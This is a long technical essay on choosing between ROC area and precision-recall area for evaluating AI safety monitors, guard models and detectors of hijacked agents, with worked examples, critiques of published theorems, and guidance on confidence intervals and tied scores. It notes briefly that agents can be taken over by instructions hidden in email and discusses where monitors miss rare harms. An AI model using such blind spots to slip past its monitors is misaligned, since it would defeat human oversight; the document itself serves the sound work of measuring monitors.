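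Monitors for AI agents have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studied detectors that check the record of an agent's tool calls for signs that an attacker has taken control, such as through instructions hidden in an email. One detector had a ROC area of 0.879. Its threshold was set to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. If 2% of sessions were attacked, its precision would be 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. With equal numbers of attacked and normal sessions, the same threshold would give a precision of about 80%.

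A precision of 0.076 can't be inferred from a ROC area of 0.879, even if the base rate is known, because precision also depends on which negatives are in the test set. When Abbasi and colleagues kept the attack rate at 2% and changed only the share of hard negatives (harmless sessions that resemble attacks), precision ranged from 0.039 to 0.117.

People who run monitors care about false positives. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, write that in their experience deploying guard models, false positives can seriously harm the user experience and raise maintenance costs. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) treats false alarms from agent monitors as a large enough problem to need a second model, which searches the flagged sessions for safe ones.

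Like the ROC area, however, AUPRC doesn't show the precision at the threshold in use. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 guard models. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of model responses, Google's ShieldGemma 2B has an AUPRC of 0.909 but an F1 score of 0.262 at the standard threshold of 0.5. The high AUPRC means that another threshold would work far better, but a team that used the standard threshold would get the poor result.

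This complaint supports the precision-recall curve much more than the area under it. An operator can find the recall they need on the curve and read off the corresponding precision, but they can't recover that information from the area. McDermott and colleagues similarly describe curves as mainly a way to communicate with the people who will deploy a model, and areas as mainly a way to compare models before anyone knows how they will be used.

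Anyone who knows the base rate can also calculate precision from a point on the ROC curve, so ROC analysis doesn't entirely leave precision out. The operator can use the base rate of live traffic for this, which is an advantage over a precision-recall curve that reflects the test set's base rate. Readers rarely do this arithmetic, which is a fair reason to publish a plot of precision but not a reason to prefer one area to the other.

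### ROC areas bunch near 1

Good monitors often have ROC areas above 0.95, so the differences between them look small. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), two ways of building a probe for harmful requests differ by only 0.013 in average ROC area across 12 language models (0.975 and 0.962), but by about 0.10 in average recall at a 1% false positive rate (0.706 and 0.607).

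The larger gap isn't necessarily better evidence, because results also varied much more between models on the second measure, by about 0.10 for one method and 0.15 for the other, compared with 0.010 and 0.027 for the ROC area. Relative to this variation, the two gaps are about the same size. *Resolving power* (2023) raises the same concern about precision-recall curves, which are imprecise when the sample is small and positives are rare, and asks whether their advantages outweigh this imprecision.

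Saito and Rehmsmeier provide a real case for testing this complaint. They ran five programs that find genes for microRNAs on two datasets. MicroRNAs are short RNA molecules that regulate other genes. The first dataset contained 819 known microRNAs and 11,060 fake ones made by shuffling real sequences. The second came from the genome of the worm *C. elegans* and had 111 positives and 13,444 negatives, a base rate of 0.8%.

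| Program | ROC area, shuffled | ROC area, worm | AUPRC, shuffled | AUPRC, worm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiRFinder | 0.992 | 0.772 | 0.945 | 0.106 |
| miPred | 0.991 | 0.707 | 0.976 | 0.024 |
| ProMiR | 0.974 | 0.711 | 0.801 | 0.035 |
| RNAfold | 0.964 | 0.706 | 0.670 | 0.015 |
| RNAmicro | 0.858 | 0.886 | 0.559 | 0.054 |

On the shuffled dataset, the top four ROC areas lie between 0.964 and 0.992, while the AUPRCs of the same programs range from 0.670 to 0.976. The two measures put the programs in almost the same order, even though the AUPRCs are more spread out and so look more informative. Only MiRFinder and miPred swap places, and Saito and Rehmsmeier consider the difference between the two programs' ROC areas too small to matter in practice.

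A measure can give high values and still rank models correctly. McDermott and colleagues argue that, when comparing models, it matters whether the measure rewards the right improvements, not how high the scores are. The difference between the ROC areas here is also clearer when they are measured from 1 instead of from 0. RNAfold's 0.964 means that, on average, about 400 of the 11,060 negatives score above a positive, while MiRFinder's 0.992 means that about 90 do. Readers can calculate these counts by subtracting the ROC area from 1 and multiplying by the number of negatives, without switching to another measure.

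On the worm dataset, the two measures rank different tools first. RNAmicro has the highest ROC area, 0.886, but an AUPRC of only 0.054. MiRFinder has the highest AUPRC, 0.106, with a ROC area of 0.772. Their ROC curves cross, with MiRFinder doing better at low false positive rates and RNAmicro doing better over most of the remaining range.

Saito and Rehmsmeier note that MiRFinder can reach a precision of about 25% at a recall of 25%, which would mean about 28 real microRNAs in a list of roughly 110 candidates. For a biologist who can run about a hundred experiments, MiRFinder is the better program, and it has the higher AUPRC but not the higher ROC area. A safety team with few reviewers and a long queue is in a similar position. This is probably the paper's best evidence for AUPRC, and it doesn't depend on ROC areas being bunched together, since those of the two programs differ by more than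 0.1.

There are two reasons for caution. First, the negatives in the worm dataset were candidates that didn't match a database of known microRNAs, so some may have been real microRNAs that nobody had found yet. Such labeling errors would do the most damage near the top of the ranking, where AUPRC is most sensitive. Second, RNAmicro might be the better choice for a biologist who wanted to find nearly all the microRNAs, although either program would produce an enormous number of false leads.

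### What AI safety papers report

In a recent guard-model paper, *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) make the usual argument that AUPRC and F1 matter more than the ROC area or accuracy because harmful pairs make up only 3.7% of their data. They don't report the ROC area.

The study tested whether a monitor can judge a conversation from the prompt alone or needs to see the response. It gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight language models and used another model to label each response as harmful if it went along with a malicious request. The test set has 6,998 pairs of prompts and responses, of which about 249 (3.56%) are harmful. The study tested five classifiers before and after fine-tuning them (training them further) on the study's own data. The table shows each classifier's AUPRC.

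| Classifier | Before fine-tuning, prompt only | Before fine-tuning, with response | After fine-tuning, prompt only | After fine-tuning, with response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.037 | 0.252 | 0.052 | 0.885 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.041 | 0.615 | 0.379 | 0.685 |
| LAYA | 0.060 | 0.099 | 0.510 | 0.706 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.071 | 0.076 | 0.444 | 0.683 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.302 | 0.357 | 0.459 | 0.646 |

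Random scoring would give a precision-recall area of about 0.036. Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, performed at chance level when it saw only the prompt and had not been fine-tuned. With fine-tuning and the response, it reached 0.885 (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 0.93). It reached only 0.052 with fine-tuning but no response at test time, and only 0.252 with the response but no fine-tuning. The prompt-only result after fine-tuning may be unfairly low, because Mishra and colleagues trained the classifiers on prompts and responses together and then withheld the response.

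At the threshold Mishra and colleagues chose, the fine-tuned Llama Guard had a recall of 88% and a precision of 75%. It caught about 218 harmful pairs in the test set and flagged about 73 harmless ones. They stress that a guard with low precision would block many safe conversations. But harmful pairs are far more common in their test set than in ordinary traffic. With the same recall and false positive rate but a base rate of 0.1%, precision would be about 7%.

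The main findings don't depend on using AUPRC. A classifier that goes from chance level to catching 88% of the harmful pairs with few false flags would also show a large improvement in ROC area. The choice of metric might matter for the other four classifiers, whose AUPRCs after fine-tuning lie between 0.646 and 0.706. But their confidence intervals overlap, and Mishra and colleagues sensibly decline to rank them. The labels add uncertainty too. When two people checked the same 1,050 pairs, one marked 161 as harmful and the other marked 103.

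AUPRC is more useful in another part of the study, where the classifiers see only the beginning of a response. Llama Guard reaches an AUPRC of about 0.78 after seeing 30% of the response. Mishra and colleagues chose its threshold for complete responses, so F1 at that threshold may understate how well it can classify partial ones. AUPRC avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. This is a good reason to report an area, but it applies equally to the ROC area.

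Other guard-model papers justify AUPRC only by its independence from a threshold. Lek and colleagues use AUPRC and F1 as their main measures and explain that AUPRC averages over all thresholds. Chu and colleagues, who raised Llama Guard's AUPRC from 0.654 to 0.970 by adapting it to the Chinese used in Taiwan, chose the measure because it doesn't depend on a threshold. Positives make up 20% of their test set, compared with 7.18% of the data they had collected, so rarity was hardly the main concern. Neither explanation favors AUPRC over the ROC area, which doesn't depend on a threshold either.

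Lek and colleagues' results also show why papers tend to report F1 alongside AUPRC. Qwen3Guard 8B has the best average AUPRC, at 0.941, compared with 0.927 for their own model, LLaDA-Guard. At a threshold of 0.5, however, LLaDA-Guard has the better average F1, at 0.849 against 0.828. The reversal is sharper on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, where Qwen3Guard 4B leads LLaDA-Guard on AUPRC by 0.905 to 0.845 but trails on F1 by 0.690 to 0.776. Some papers, such as *RealGuard* (2026), omit the ranking measures and compare guard models by F1.

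Work on probes and agent monitors more often keeps the ROC area. Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, reports both areas and the false positive rate at 90% recall for monitors that try to predict an agent's unsafe actions, but states the headline results in ROC area. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which uses probes to detect mistaken tool calls, reverses the usual argument by treating the ROC area as the more reliable measure for comparing language models, because the share of mistaken calls differs between them. It divides each AUPRC by the base rate before making any comparison.

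Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents and found that only four included any ROC or precision-recall curve or summary. In the test sets that contained both classes, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share. In their own experiments, Abbasi and colleagues report AUPRC at attack rates from 1% to 10% alongside the ROC area, citing McDermott and colleagues' doubts about preferring AUPRC whenever positives are rare.

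## Which ranking mistakes each area penalises most

Abbasi and colleagues cite doubts that McDermott and colleagues raised in a 2024 paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. McDermott's group argues that the rarity of a class is the wrong reason to choose AUPRC over the ROC area. The two areas penalise different ranking mistakes, so the choice should depend on which mistakes matter for the task. That conclusion is sound, and it is especially relevant to monitors that cover several kinds of harm. The mathematics behind it is weaker, because one of the paper's three theorems is false as stated and another is true but would hold for almost any metric.

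### The cost of a misordered pair

Theorem 1 of the paper writes AUPRC in the same form as the ROC area, as 1 minus an average over the positives. Let F be the false positive rate at a positive's score, q the share of all cases that the monitor flags at that threshold, and b the base rate. Taking means over the positives,

ROC area = 1 − mean of F

AUPRC = 1 − (1−b) × mean of (F / q)

The quantity (1−b)×F/q is the share of flagged cases that are negative, or 1 minus precision, so the second line rearranges the definition of AUPRC to isolate the difference between the two areas. Because 1−b is fixed for a given dataset, only the division by q sets AUPRC apart. Near the top of the list q is small, so the same false positive rate lowers AUPRC much more there.

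In a finite list, the theorem comes down to counting pairs in which a negative ranks above a positive. Every such pair lowers the ROC area by the same amount, 1 divided by the product of the numbers of positives and negatives. It lowers average precision by 1 divided by the product of the number of positives and the rank of the positive in that pair. The ten-case ranking, with positives at ranks 1, 3 and 6, has four misordered pairs:

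| Misordered pair | Loss of ROC area | Loss of average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Negative at 2, positive at 3 | 0.048 | 0.111 |
| Negative at 2, positive at 6 | 0.048 | 0.056 |
| Negative at 4, positive at 6 | 0.048 | 0.056 |
| Negative at 5, positive at 6 | 0.048 | 0.056 |
| Total | 0.190 | 0.278 |

Subtracting the totals from 1 gives the earlier values of 0.810 for ROC area and 0.722 for average precision. The negative at rank 2 lowers both areas the most because it outranks two positives. It lowers ROC area by twice as much as the negative at rank 4 does, and average precision by three times as much.

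### Fixing one mistake at a time

McDermott and colleagues define a mistake as a negative directly above a positive, and a fix as swapping the two. Their Theorem 2 says that every fix raises the ROC area by the same amount, while a fix higher up the list always raises AUPRC by more than one lower down. The ten-case ranking has two such mistakes and behaves as the theorem predicts:

| Fix | Gain in ROC area | Gain in average precision |
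|---|---|---|
| Swap ranks 2 and 3 | 1/21 = 0.048 | 0.111 |
| Swap ranks 5 and 6 | 1/21 = 0.048 | 0.033 |

The part about the ROC area is always true, since each swap repairs exactly one pair. The part about AUPRC is not. Suppose a swap lifts the m-th positive from rank k+1 to rank k. The precision at that positive rises from m/(k+1) to m/k, and the precision at every other positive stays the same. The sum of the precisions therefore rises by

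m/k − m/(k+1) = m / (k × (k+1))

and dividing by the number of positives gives the gain in average precision. The denominator grows quickly down the list, which favors fixes at the top. But m grows too, because positives further down have more positives above them.

The proof in the paper's appendix leaves out m. It takes the gain from a swap to be proportional to 1/q, because the swap removes one false positive at one threshold and AUPRC weights false positives by 1/q. This assumes that q stays the same, but lifting the positive by one rank also shortens the list of flagged cases from k+1 to k. With that change included, the gain is the proof's figure, 1/(k+1), multiplied by the precision after the swap, m/k. The theorem therefore holds if precision never rises further down the list, but it can fail if precision rises fast enough.

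Moving a positive up one place can add more to the sum of precisions when that positive is lower in the list. In a list of ten negatives, eleven positives, one negative and one positive, in that order, moving the positive at rank 11 up one place adds 1/110, or 0.009. Moving the positive at rank 23 up one place adds 12/506, or 0.024, which is more than two and a half times as much.

Adding 11,977 negatives at the bottom of that ranking makes it look more realistic. The test set then has a base rate of 0.1% and a ROC area of 0.999, and neither gain changes. A monitor could produce a similar ranking if one harmless template in the traffic, such as a quoted safety policy, happened to get its highest scores.

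For most monitors, the area under the precision-recall curve still strongly tends to penalise mistakes near the top of the ranking most. *Nonparametric Estimation of the Precision-Recall Curve* (Clémençon and Vayatis, 2009) shows that precision never rises with recall when a higher score always means a higher chance that the case is positive. Such a monitor meets the condition for Theorem 2, except where random variation in a small dataset makes precision rise.

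Su, Yuan and Zhu (2013), in *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction*, estimate how strong the tendency is. They model a ranking as a top zone, in which positives make up a constant share β of the cases, followed by a remainder in which the share is lower. After rescaling both areas so that a random ranking gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1, they find that

rescaled average precision ≈ β × rescaled ROC area

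Two monitors can have the same ROC area even if one has a short top zone with a high share of positives and the other has a long top zone with a low share. If those shares are 50% and 5%, the first monitor's rescaled average precision is about ten times the second's. The relationship also held approximately in simulations that did not use the two-zone model, with 500 cases and base rates of 10% and 50%. Su and colleagues consider the emphasis on the top an advantage because the start of the list usually matters most in medical screening, while McDermott and colleagues describe it as a bias. Which view is right depends on how the list is used.

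### The best possible ranking is the same for both

When two monitors are compared, ROC area and AUPRC can be higher for different monitors only if neither ranks cases ideally. The ideal ranking is by likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a given kind of case occurs among positives than among negatives. Ma, Lyu and Zhang (2026) prove in *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* that no other ranking has a higher ROC area or AUPRC.

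The reason is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that ranking by likelihood ratio gives the lowest possible false positive rate at any given recall. No other ranking therefore has a higher ROC curve at any point, and Davis and Goadrich proved that the same then holds for precision-recall curves.

The base rate does not affect the ideal order, because ranking cases by their probability of being positive gives the same order as ranking them by likelihood ratio, however rare positives are. If a team could train a perfect monitor, it would not matter which area the team used to choose one.

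Real monitors, particularly small ones such as linear probes, may be unable to represent the ideal order. Such a model has to rank some cases badly, and the way a team trains and selects it affects which ones. Ma and colleagues show that adding synthetic positives to the training data can change the order such a model learns, sometimes for the better. When the model can represent the ideal order, they find that synthetic data does little beyond reducing random error, and may add error of its own. Whether the team selects models by AUPRC or ROC area also matters, because the metric determines which imperfect ranking it chooses.

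### Groups with different base rates

The most serious criticism of AUPRC is that it can favor one group of cases over another. Suppose a dataset contains two groups, and positives are much rarer in one of them. In Theorem 3, McDermott and colleagues assume that the monitor is perfectly calibrated on the group with the lower base rate, so that, for example, 20% of that group's cases with a score of 0.2 are positive. They conclude that as that group's base rate approaches zero, the fix that raises AUPRC most will almost certainly involve two cases from the other group.

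This result depends mostly on the calibration assumption. A calibrated monitor's average score for a group equals the group's base rate, so as the base rate approaches zero, almost all of the group's scores do too. The group ends up at the bottom of the pooled list, and the mistakes near the top all belong to the other group.

The theorem is true, but it doesn't distinguish AUPRC from the ROC area. It keeps the dataset size fixed while one group's base rate falls. Eventually that group has no positives, so it contains no mistakes to fix. Its negatives also rank below the other group's positives, so there are no mistakes between the groups either. Optimising any metric, or even choosing at random, would then fix a mistake within the group that still has positives. For the same reason, the proof doesn't need the faulty Theorem 2, although it cites it.

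The case of practical interest is a group that still has some positives, most of them with low scores. The gain formula suggests that AUPRC will usually give fixes in such a group less credit than the ROC area does, but experiments are needed to measure how much less.

McDermott and colleagues ran a synthetic test with base rates of 5% in one group and 1% in the other. On 20 random datasets, they started from scores with a ROC area of about 0.85 and improved the ranking step by step, optimising either AUPRC or the ROC area. The 5% group improved much more than the 1% group when they optimised AUPRC, while both groups improved together when they optimised the ROC area.

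The experiments used two main procedures, one of which provides much weaker evidence. That procedure fixed one mistake per step. To represent AUPRC, it always fixed the highest-scoring mistake, relying on Theorem 2 instead of calculating which fix raised AUPRC most. To represent the ROC area, it fixed a random mistake. The groups would therefore have diverged even if fixing the highest-scoring mistake did not raise AUPRC most.

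The better procedure generated several random reorderings at each step, calculated the metric for each and kept the best. When the metric was AUPRC, the ROC area of the 1% group fell. But each group had only 100 cases, so the 1% group had about one positive, and its ROC area depended on the rank of that one case. Averaging over 20 datasets helps, but the test still models a monitor at a very small scale.

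They also trained models on four public datasets about income, reoffending, law students and hospital patients. In each dataset they compared groups by sex and by race, making eight comparisons in total. They asked whether models with a high overall AUPRC tended to work better for the group with the higher base rate, and whether this tendency was stronger than for models with a high overall ROC area.

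Results were mixed where the two groups had similar base rates. As the difference in base rates grew, AUPRC was more strongly associated with an advantage for the group with the higher base rate (rank correlation 0.905, p = 0.002). This correlation is strong, but it comes from eight comparisons on four datasets, and the effects were mild. The base rates in these datasets also differed by much less than the factor of five in the synthetic test. The base rates of different harms in chatbot traffic can differ by more than a factor of five, so the effect might be larger for safety monitors, although these experiments did not include any.

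### Several kinds of harm in one score

The groups in these experiments contain both positives and negatives. For a monitor, the closest equivalent is a topic, such as all questions about biology. Kinds of harm are slightly different because they divide up only the positives and share the same negatives. With either grouping, the lower a positive ranks, the less average precision changes when it moves past a negative.

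Pooled AUPRC, which counts every kind of harm as positive, therefore gives little weight to harms that the monitor scores low. These will often be the rarest harms, because the monitor has had few examples to learn from. But rarity alone doesn't reduce a harm's weight, since cases of a rare harm that the monitor scores high count as much as any others near the top of the ranking.

An invented test set of 10,000 cases includes 90 fraud attempts and 10 requests for help with biological weapons. In each of the three rankings below, the monitor puts every fraud attempt above every weapons request.

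| Ranking | Pooled ROC area | Pooled AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud in the top 90 places, weapons requests spread evenly over all the rest | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Fraud in the top 90 places, weapons requests spread over the rest of the top 1,000 | 0.995 | 0.92 |
| Like the first row, but with five harmless cases above all the fraud | 0.95 | 0.76 |

The monitor in the first row cannot recognize weapons requests, yet its AUPRC of 0.90 would look excellent in a paper. Moving those requests into the top tenth of the list is a big improvement but raises AUPRC by only 0.02, while letting five harmless cases reach the top lowers it by 0.14. A team choosing between versions by pooled AUPRC would have a strong reason to fix the five false alarms and almost none to improve detection of weapons requests.

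The ROC area rises more with the improvement, but the failure is just as hard to see from a value of 0.95. It becomes visible when we calculate separate figures for the weapons requests, comparing them only with the harmless cases. Their ROC area then rises from 0.50 in the first row to 0.95 in the second, and their AUPRC rises about tenfold, from roughly 0.001 to 0.013.

Neither area takes severity into account. Even the ideal ranking wouldn't solve this, because it is ideal only for the pooled label, which treats weapons requests and fraud attempts alike. If one type of message contains one weapons request in 200 and another contains one fraud attempt in 50, the ideal ranking puts the first type below the second, although the weapons request may be far more dangerous.

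Published results show how much performance can differ between kinds of harm:

- *SafeVision* (2025), which tests monitors for images, reports AUPRC for ten classes of harm. Llama Guard 3's results range from 0.006 to 0.615, and those of the paper's own model from 0.737 to 0.979.
- *Poly-Guard* (2025) tests guard models against the policies of real platforms. On its Instagram cases, the average F1 score over all the models is 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation.
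- *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares guard models at a false positive rate of at most 5%. Its own model catches 95% of harmful responses in a category for non-sexual threats to child safety, while none of the eight alternatives catches more than 43%.

Differences in base rate probably explain some of the spread between classes in *SafeVision*, so comparing monitors within a class is safer than comparing classes.

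The area also depends on which examples count as negatives. *SafeVision* treats images from every other class as negatives, which suits a monitor that has to name the kind of harm. If a monitor gives only one overall risk score, this would lower the area for weapons whenever the monitor correctly ranked a fraud attempt near the top. Leaving other harms out of the calculation avoids this problem.

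Reporting a separate figure for each risk category requires enough cases in each, which is hardest for the rarest harms. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* reports AUPRC by category only where there are at least 30 false alarms and 30 genuine ones. A team that followed this rule might be unable to report a figure for the harm it feared most unless it collected or wrote more test cases.

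### What this means for choosing a metric

McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false positives are much worse than misses and fairness between groups is not a concern, as when choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests. They recommend the ROC area when misses are serious, several groups must all benefit, or nobody yet knows how the model will be used. They still encourage researchers to report both. In their literature search, they found medical studies that used AUPRC because positives were rare, even though high recall was the priority.

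*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) makes the same distinction between rarity and cost. It rejects the claim that the ROC area is misleading on imbalanced data, and warns against confusing class imbalance with the costs of different errors. Suicide threats and insults might be equally rare, but missing a threat could do far more harm.

An early response to McDermott and colleagues, Blopig's *Optimising for PR AUC vs ROC AUC*, agrees that optimizing a model for AUPRC favors fixing high-scoring mistakes. The post, from the blog of a protein informatics group at Oxford, still recommends reporting AUPRC beside the ROC area, partly because a high ROC area can make people outside a field think a problem is solved. This is reasonable because reporting a number does less harm than using it to choose between models, but researchers often end up trying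 to improve the numbers they report prominently.

The strongest argument for using AUPRC in AI safety is that reviewers are scarce. The study of agent false alarms is an example, though its positives are the false alarms themselves. On an outside benchmark, the new method beat an existing one by only 4.33 points of AUPRC on a 100-point scale, but it found 42.4% more false alarms when reviewers could check just the top 5% of alarms.

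AUPRC can favor the wrong monitor even when reviewers are scarce. Suppose two monitors each rank 10 positives and 9,990 negatives. Monitor A ranks 10 negatives first, then all 10 positives. Monitor B ranks nine positives first, then 100 negatives, then the last positive.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| ROC area | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| AUPRC | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Positives in the first 10 cases | 0 | 9 |
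| Positives in the first 20 cases | 10 | 9 |
| Cases to read to find all ten | 20 | 110 |

Monitor B has a much higher AUPRC than monitor A and is the right choice for a reviewer with time for ten cases. Monitor A is the better choice for a reviewer with time for twenty, particularly if a single miss could be disastrous. *Interplay of ROC and Precision-Recall AUCs* gives a formula for the highest and lowest AUPRC possible at a given ROC area, and shows that AUPRC can vary even when the ROC area is high.

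The example also shows a weakness in the advice to use the ROC area when misses are especially harmful. McDermott and colleagues argue that a metric for this situation should favor fixing low-scoring mistakes, but the ROC area weights all mistakes equally and is the same for both monitors. A measure that depends directly on the lowest-scoring positives, such as the false positive rate at the required recall, works much better. Catching all ten positives requires a false positive rate of 0.1% with monitor A and 1% with monitor B.

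Their advice also assumes that a team worried about misses will set a low threshold, but a large service can't lower its threshold very far. Suppose it handles a million messages a day, 100 of them positive, and its reviewers read the 1,000 that score highest. The table shows how much each area increases when one positive moves up the ranking past only harmless messages.

| Change in the ranking | Gain in ROC area | Gain in AUPRC | Extra positives reviewed |
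|---|---|---|---|
| The highest-ranked positive moves from rank 2 to rank 1 | 0.00000001 | 0.005 | 0 |
| The 60th positive moves from rank 1,100 to rank 900 | 0.000002 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| The last positive moves from rank 500,000 to rank 250,000 | 0.0025 | 0.000002 | 0 |

Only the second change gets another positive reviewed. Yet AUPRC gives about 40 times as much credit as it gives that change for reordering two messages that reviewers would read anyway, and the ROC area gives more than 1,000 times as much for moving a message that they will never see. A team in this position should compare monitors by their recall within the top 1,000 messages, measured separately for each kind of harm.

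*PSA*, a forum post for alignment researchers, similarly recommends reporting recall at false positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5% for classifiers that detect misaligned behavior in AI systems. It also recommends plotting the ROC curve with logarithmic scales on both axes to make the region of very low false positive rates visible.

The idea comes from research on attacks that extract private data from models. An attack that exposes one person in a thousand with certainty is a serious threat, even if it does no better than chance on everyone else. An attack that does slightly better than chance on everyone can have the same ROC area but be far less dangerous. For the same reason, a monitor that catches a few dangerous requests with near certainty can be useful even if its ROC area is mediocre. But those few requests may all belong to the most common kind of harm, and you can only see this from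 separate figures for each kind.

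## Errors in the estimate when positives are few

An AUPRC for a single kind of harm is noisier than a pooled one because it is based on fewer positives. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Meta's first guard model of that name, reports an AUPRC of 0.842 for self-harm prompts. Only 89 of the 13,997 labeled prompts were about self-harm, and the researchers kept a quarter of the data for testing. The 0.842 therefore depends on where the model ranked about 22 self-harm prompts.

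### Why the number of positives matters most

Recall is the simplest example of the problem. A monitor that catches 16 of 20 positives has a measured recall of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 92%. Adding a million harmless cases to the test set would not narrow the interval, because recall is calculated from the positives alone. Catching 160 of 200 positives would narrow it to 74% to 85%, but at a base rate of 0.1%, a team would have to label about 200,000 random cases to find 200 positives.

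These are Wilson intervals, which in effect add about two hits and two misses to the data before calculating the range. The textbook formula gives 62% to 98% for 16 out of 20, which is too optimistic. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found that the textbook interval and the basic bootstrap were the least accurate of the methods tested, and that Wilson intervals did better. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, also recommend Wilson intervals for small test sets. They point out that the textbook interval has zero width when a model gets everything right. The Wilson interval for 20 out of 20 is 84% to 100%.

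Average precision has the same weakness because it averages one precision value per positive. If a positive at rank 1 swaps places with a negative at rank 2, average precision falls by 0.5 divided by the number of positives, which is 0.25 with two positives, 0.025 with 20 and 0.0025 with 200. *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes* (2026) reports standard errors above 0.10 for classes with five or fewer positives and treats average precision for those classes as only a rough indication.

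### Confidence intervals for the area

Boyd and colleagues compared four ways of putting a 95% interval around an AUPRC estimate A from n positives:

- **Binomial.** The interval is A ± 1.96 × √(A(1−A)/n), as if A were the share of successes in n trials.
- **Logit.** The estimate is first converted to log odds, ln(A/(1−A)). The interval on that scale is ± 1.96 / √(nA(1−A)), and its two ends are then converted back.
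- **Bootstrap.** The computer draws a new dataset of the same size from the original, with replacement, and recalculates the area. After 1,000 repeats, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Positives and negatives are drawn separately to keep the base rate fixed.
- **Cross-validation.** The data are divided into ten parts, each part gives its own estimate, and the spread of the ten estimates determines the interval.

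In a simulation study with 10,000 datasets per setting, the binomial and logit intervals contained the true area at least 95% of the time. Bootstrap intervals fell below 95% on small datasets. Cross-validation intervals sometimes contained the true area less than 75% of the time, and in some settings they were still below 95% with 10,000 cases.

Cross-validation does badly because estimates of AUPRC are biased, usually upwards, when positives are few. Splitting 20 positives into ten parts leaves two in each, so all ten estimates can be wrong in the same direction. The bootstrap has a milder version of this problem because its samples repeat some positives and omit others.

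Boyd and colleagues recommend the binomial and logit intervals, which need no resampling. The logit interval is usually the better choice for a good monitor because it can't extend past 1. Assuming 22 positives, the logit interval for Llama Guard's self-harm result runs from 0.63 to 0.94. Neither formula works when the measured area is exactly 1.

Both formulas are approximations, because AUPRC isn't a share of successes and neither formula has a term for the negatives. The simulations that tested the intervals used a base rate of 10%, so they provide little evidence of how well the intervals work for harms that occur in one case in a thousand.

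Boyd and colleagues found that assuming normally distributed scores gave badly wrong estimates of the area when the assumption failed. Sahiner, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-parametric estimation of the area under the precision-recall curve*, later tested a more flexible version of that model and found its intervals at least as accurate as the alternatives, even when the scores were not normal.

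The formulas can also give the number of positives a test needs. An example from the statistics package MedCalc assumes nine negatives for every positive. Showing that an AUPRC of 0.55 is significantly above 0.40 then takes 43 positives and 387 negatives. At a base rate of 0.1%, a random sample would need about 43,000 cases to include 43 positives.

### Cases from one conversation or agent run

All these methods assume that cases are independent, but messages from the same conversation are not, and neither are actions from the same agent run. If a monitor misses the first sign that an attacker has taken over an agent, it will probably miss the next few as well, so ten positives from that run carry less information than ten from separate runs.

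A common correction divides the number of cases by the design effect, 1 + ρ(k−1), where k is the average number of cases in a group and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same group. Suppose 200 harmful actions come from 20 runs with ten in each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, so the 200 actions give about as much information as 36 independent ones.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examines a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the grouping of questions by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

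Guard-model test sets can have hidden groups too. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, seven language models answered every prompt, and the 1,535 harmful responses in the full dataset came from only 509 prompts. At that rate, the roughly 249 positives in the test set come from about 83 prompts. If all 249 were independent, the binomial formula would give an interval of 0.85 to 0.92 for their best classifier, close to the published 0.84 to 0.93. If responses to the same prompt were perfectly correlated, the interval would be 0.82 to 0.95. The correct width is probably between these two extremes.

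The usual solution is a cluster bootstrap, which draws conversations or runs with replacement, keeps every case from each one drawn, and recalculates the AUPRC. Mahato and Ren recommend this for their robot monitor because neighboring steps belong to the same attempt. With the camera partly covered, 83 attempts failed, and each contributed at most 16 steps to the positive class. Resampling individual steps would treat up to 1,328 positives as independent, although they came from only 83 attempts.

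Resampling whole groups doesn't help much if there are few of them. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for standard errors that account for grouping. Bowyer and colleagues found that these standard errors were still too small in small datasets. Anglin also tested a hierarchical bootstrap, which draws people first and then texts from each person. It was more accurate than the cluster bootstrap when each person had written a moderate number of texts, but gave intervals that were too wide when each had written only a few.

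Two monitors tested on the same cases should be compared on the same resamples. Miller recommends analyzing paired differences, because hard cases tend to be hard for both models and much of the noise cancels out. For AUPRC, this means calculating both areas on each resampled dataset and finding the interval for their difference. That interval can exclude zero even when the two monitors' separate intervals overlap.

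### Tied scores

A model judge that answers yes or no sorts all cases into two groups. One that grades from 1 to 10 sorts them into at most ten, and often fewer in practice. Cases in the same group have tied scores and no order among them, so the AUPRC depends on how the software handles ties.

Suppose a test set has four positives, and the judge gives all of them the top score, along with six negatives. Every other case is negative and scores lower. The same ten tied cases can produce very different areas:

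| Treatment of the tie | Area |
|---|---|
| File order, with the positives listed first | 1.00 |
| Straight line from a precision of 1 at zero recall | 0.70 |
| Average precision, averaged over all possible orders | 0.53 |
| Whole group at one threshold | 0.40 |
| File order, with the negatives listed first | 0.28 |

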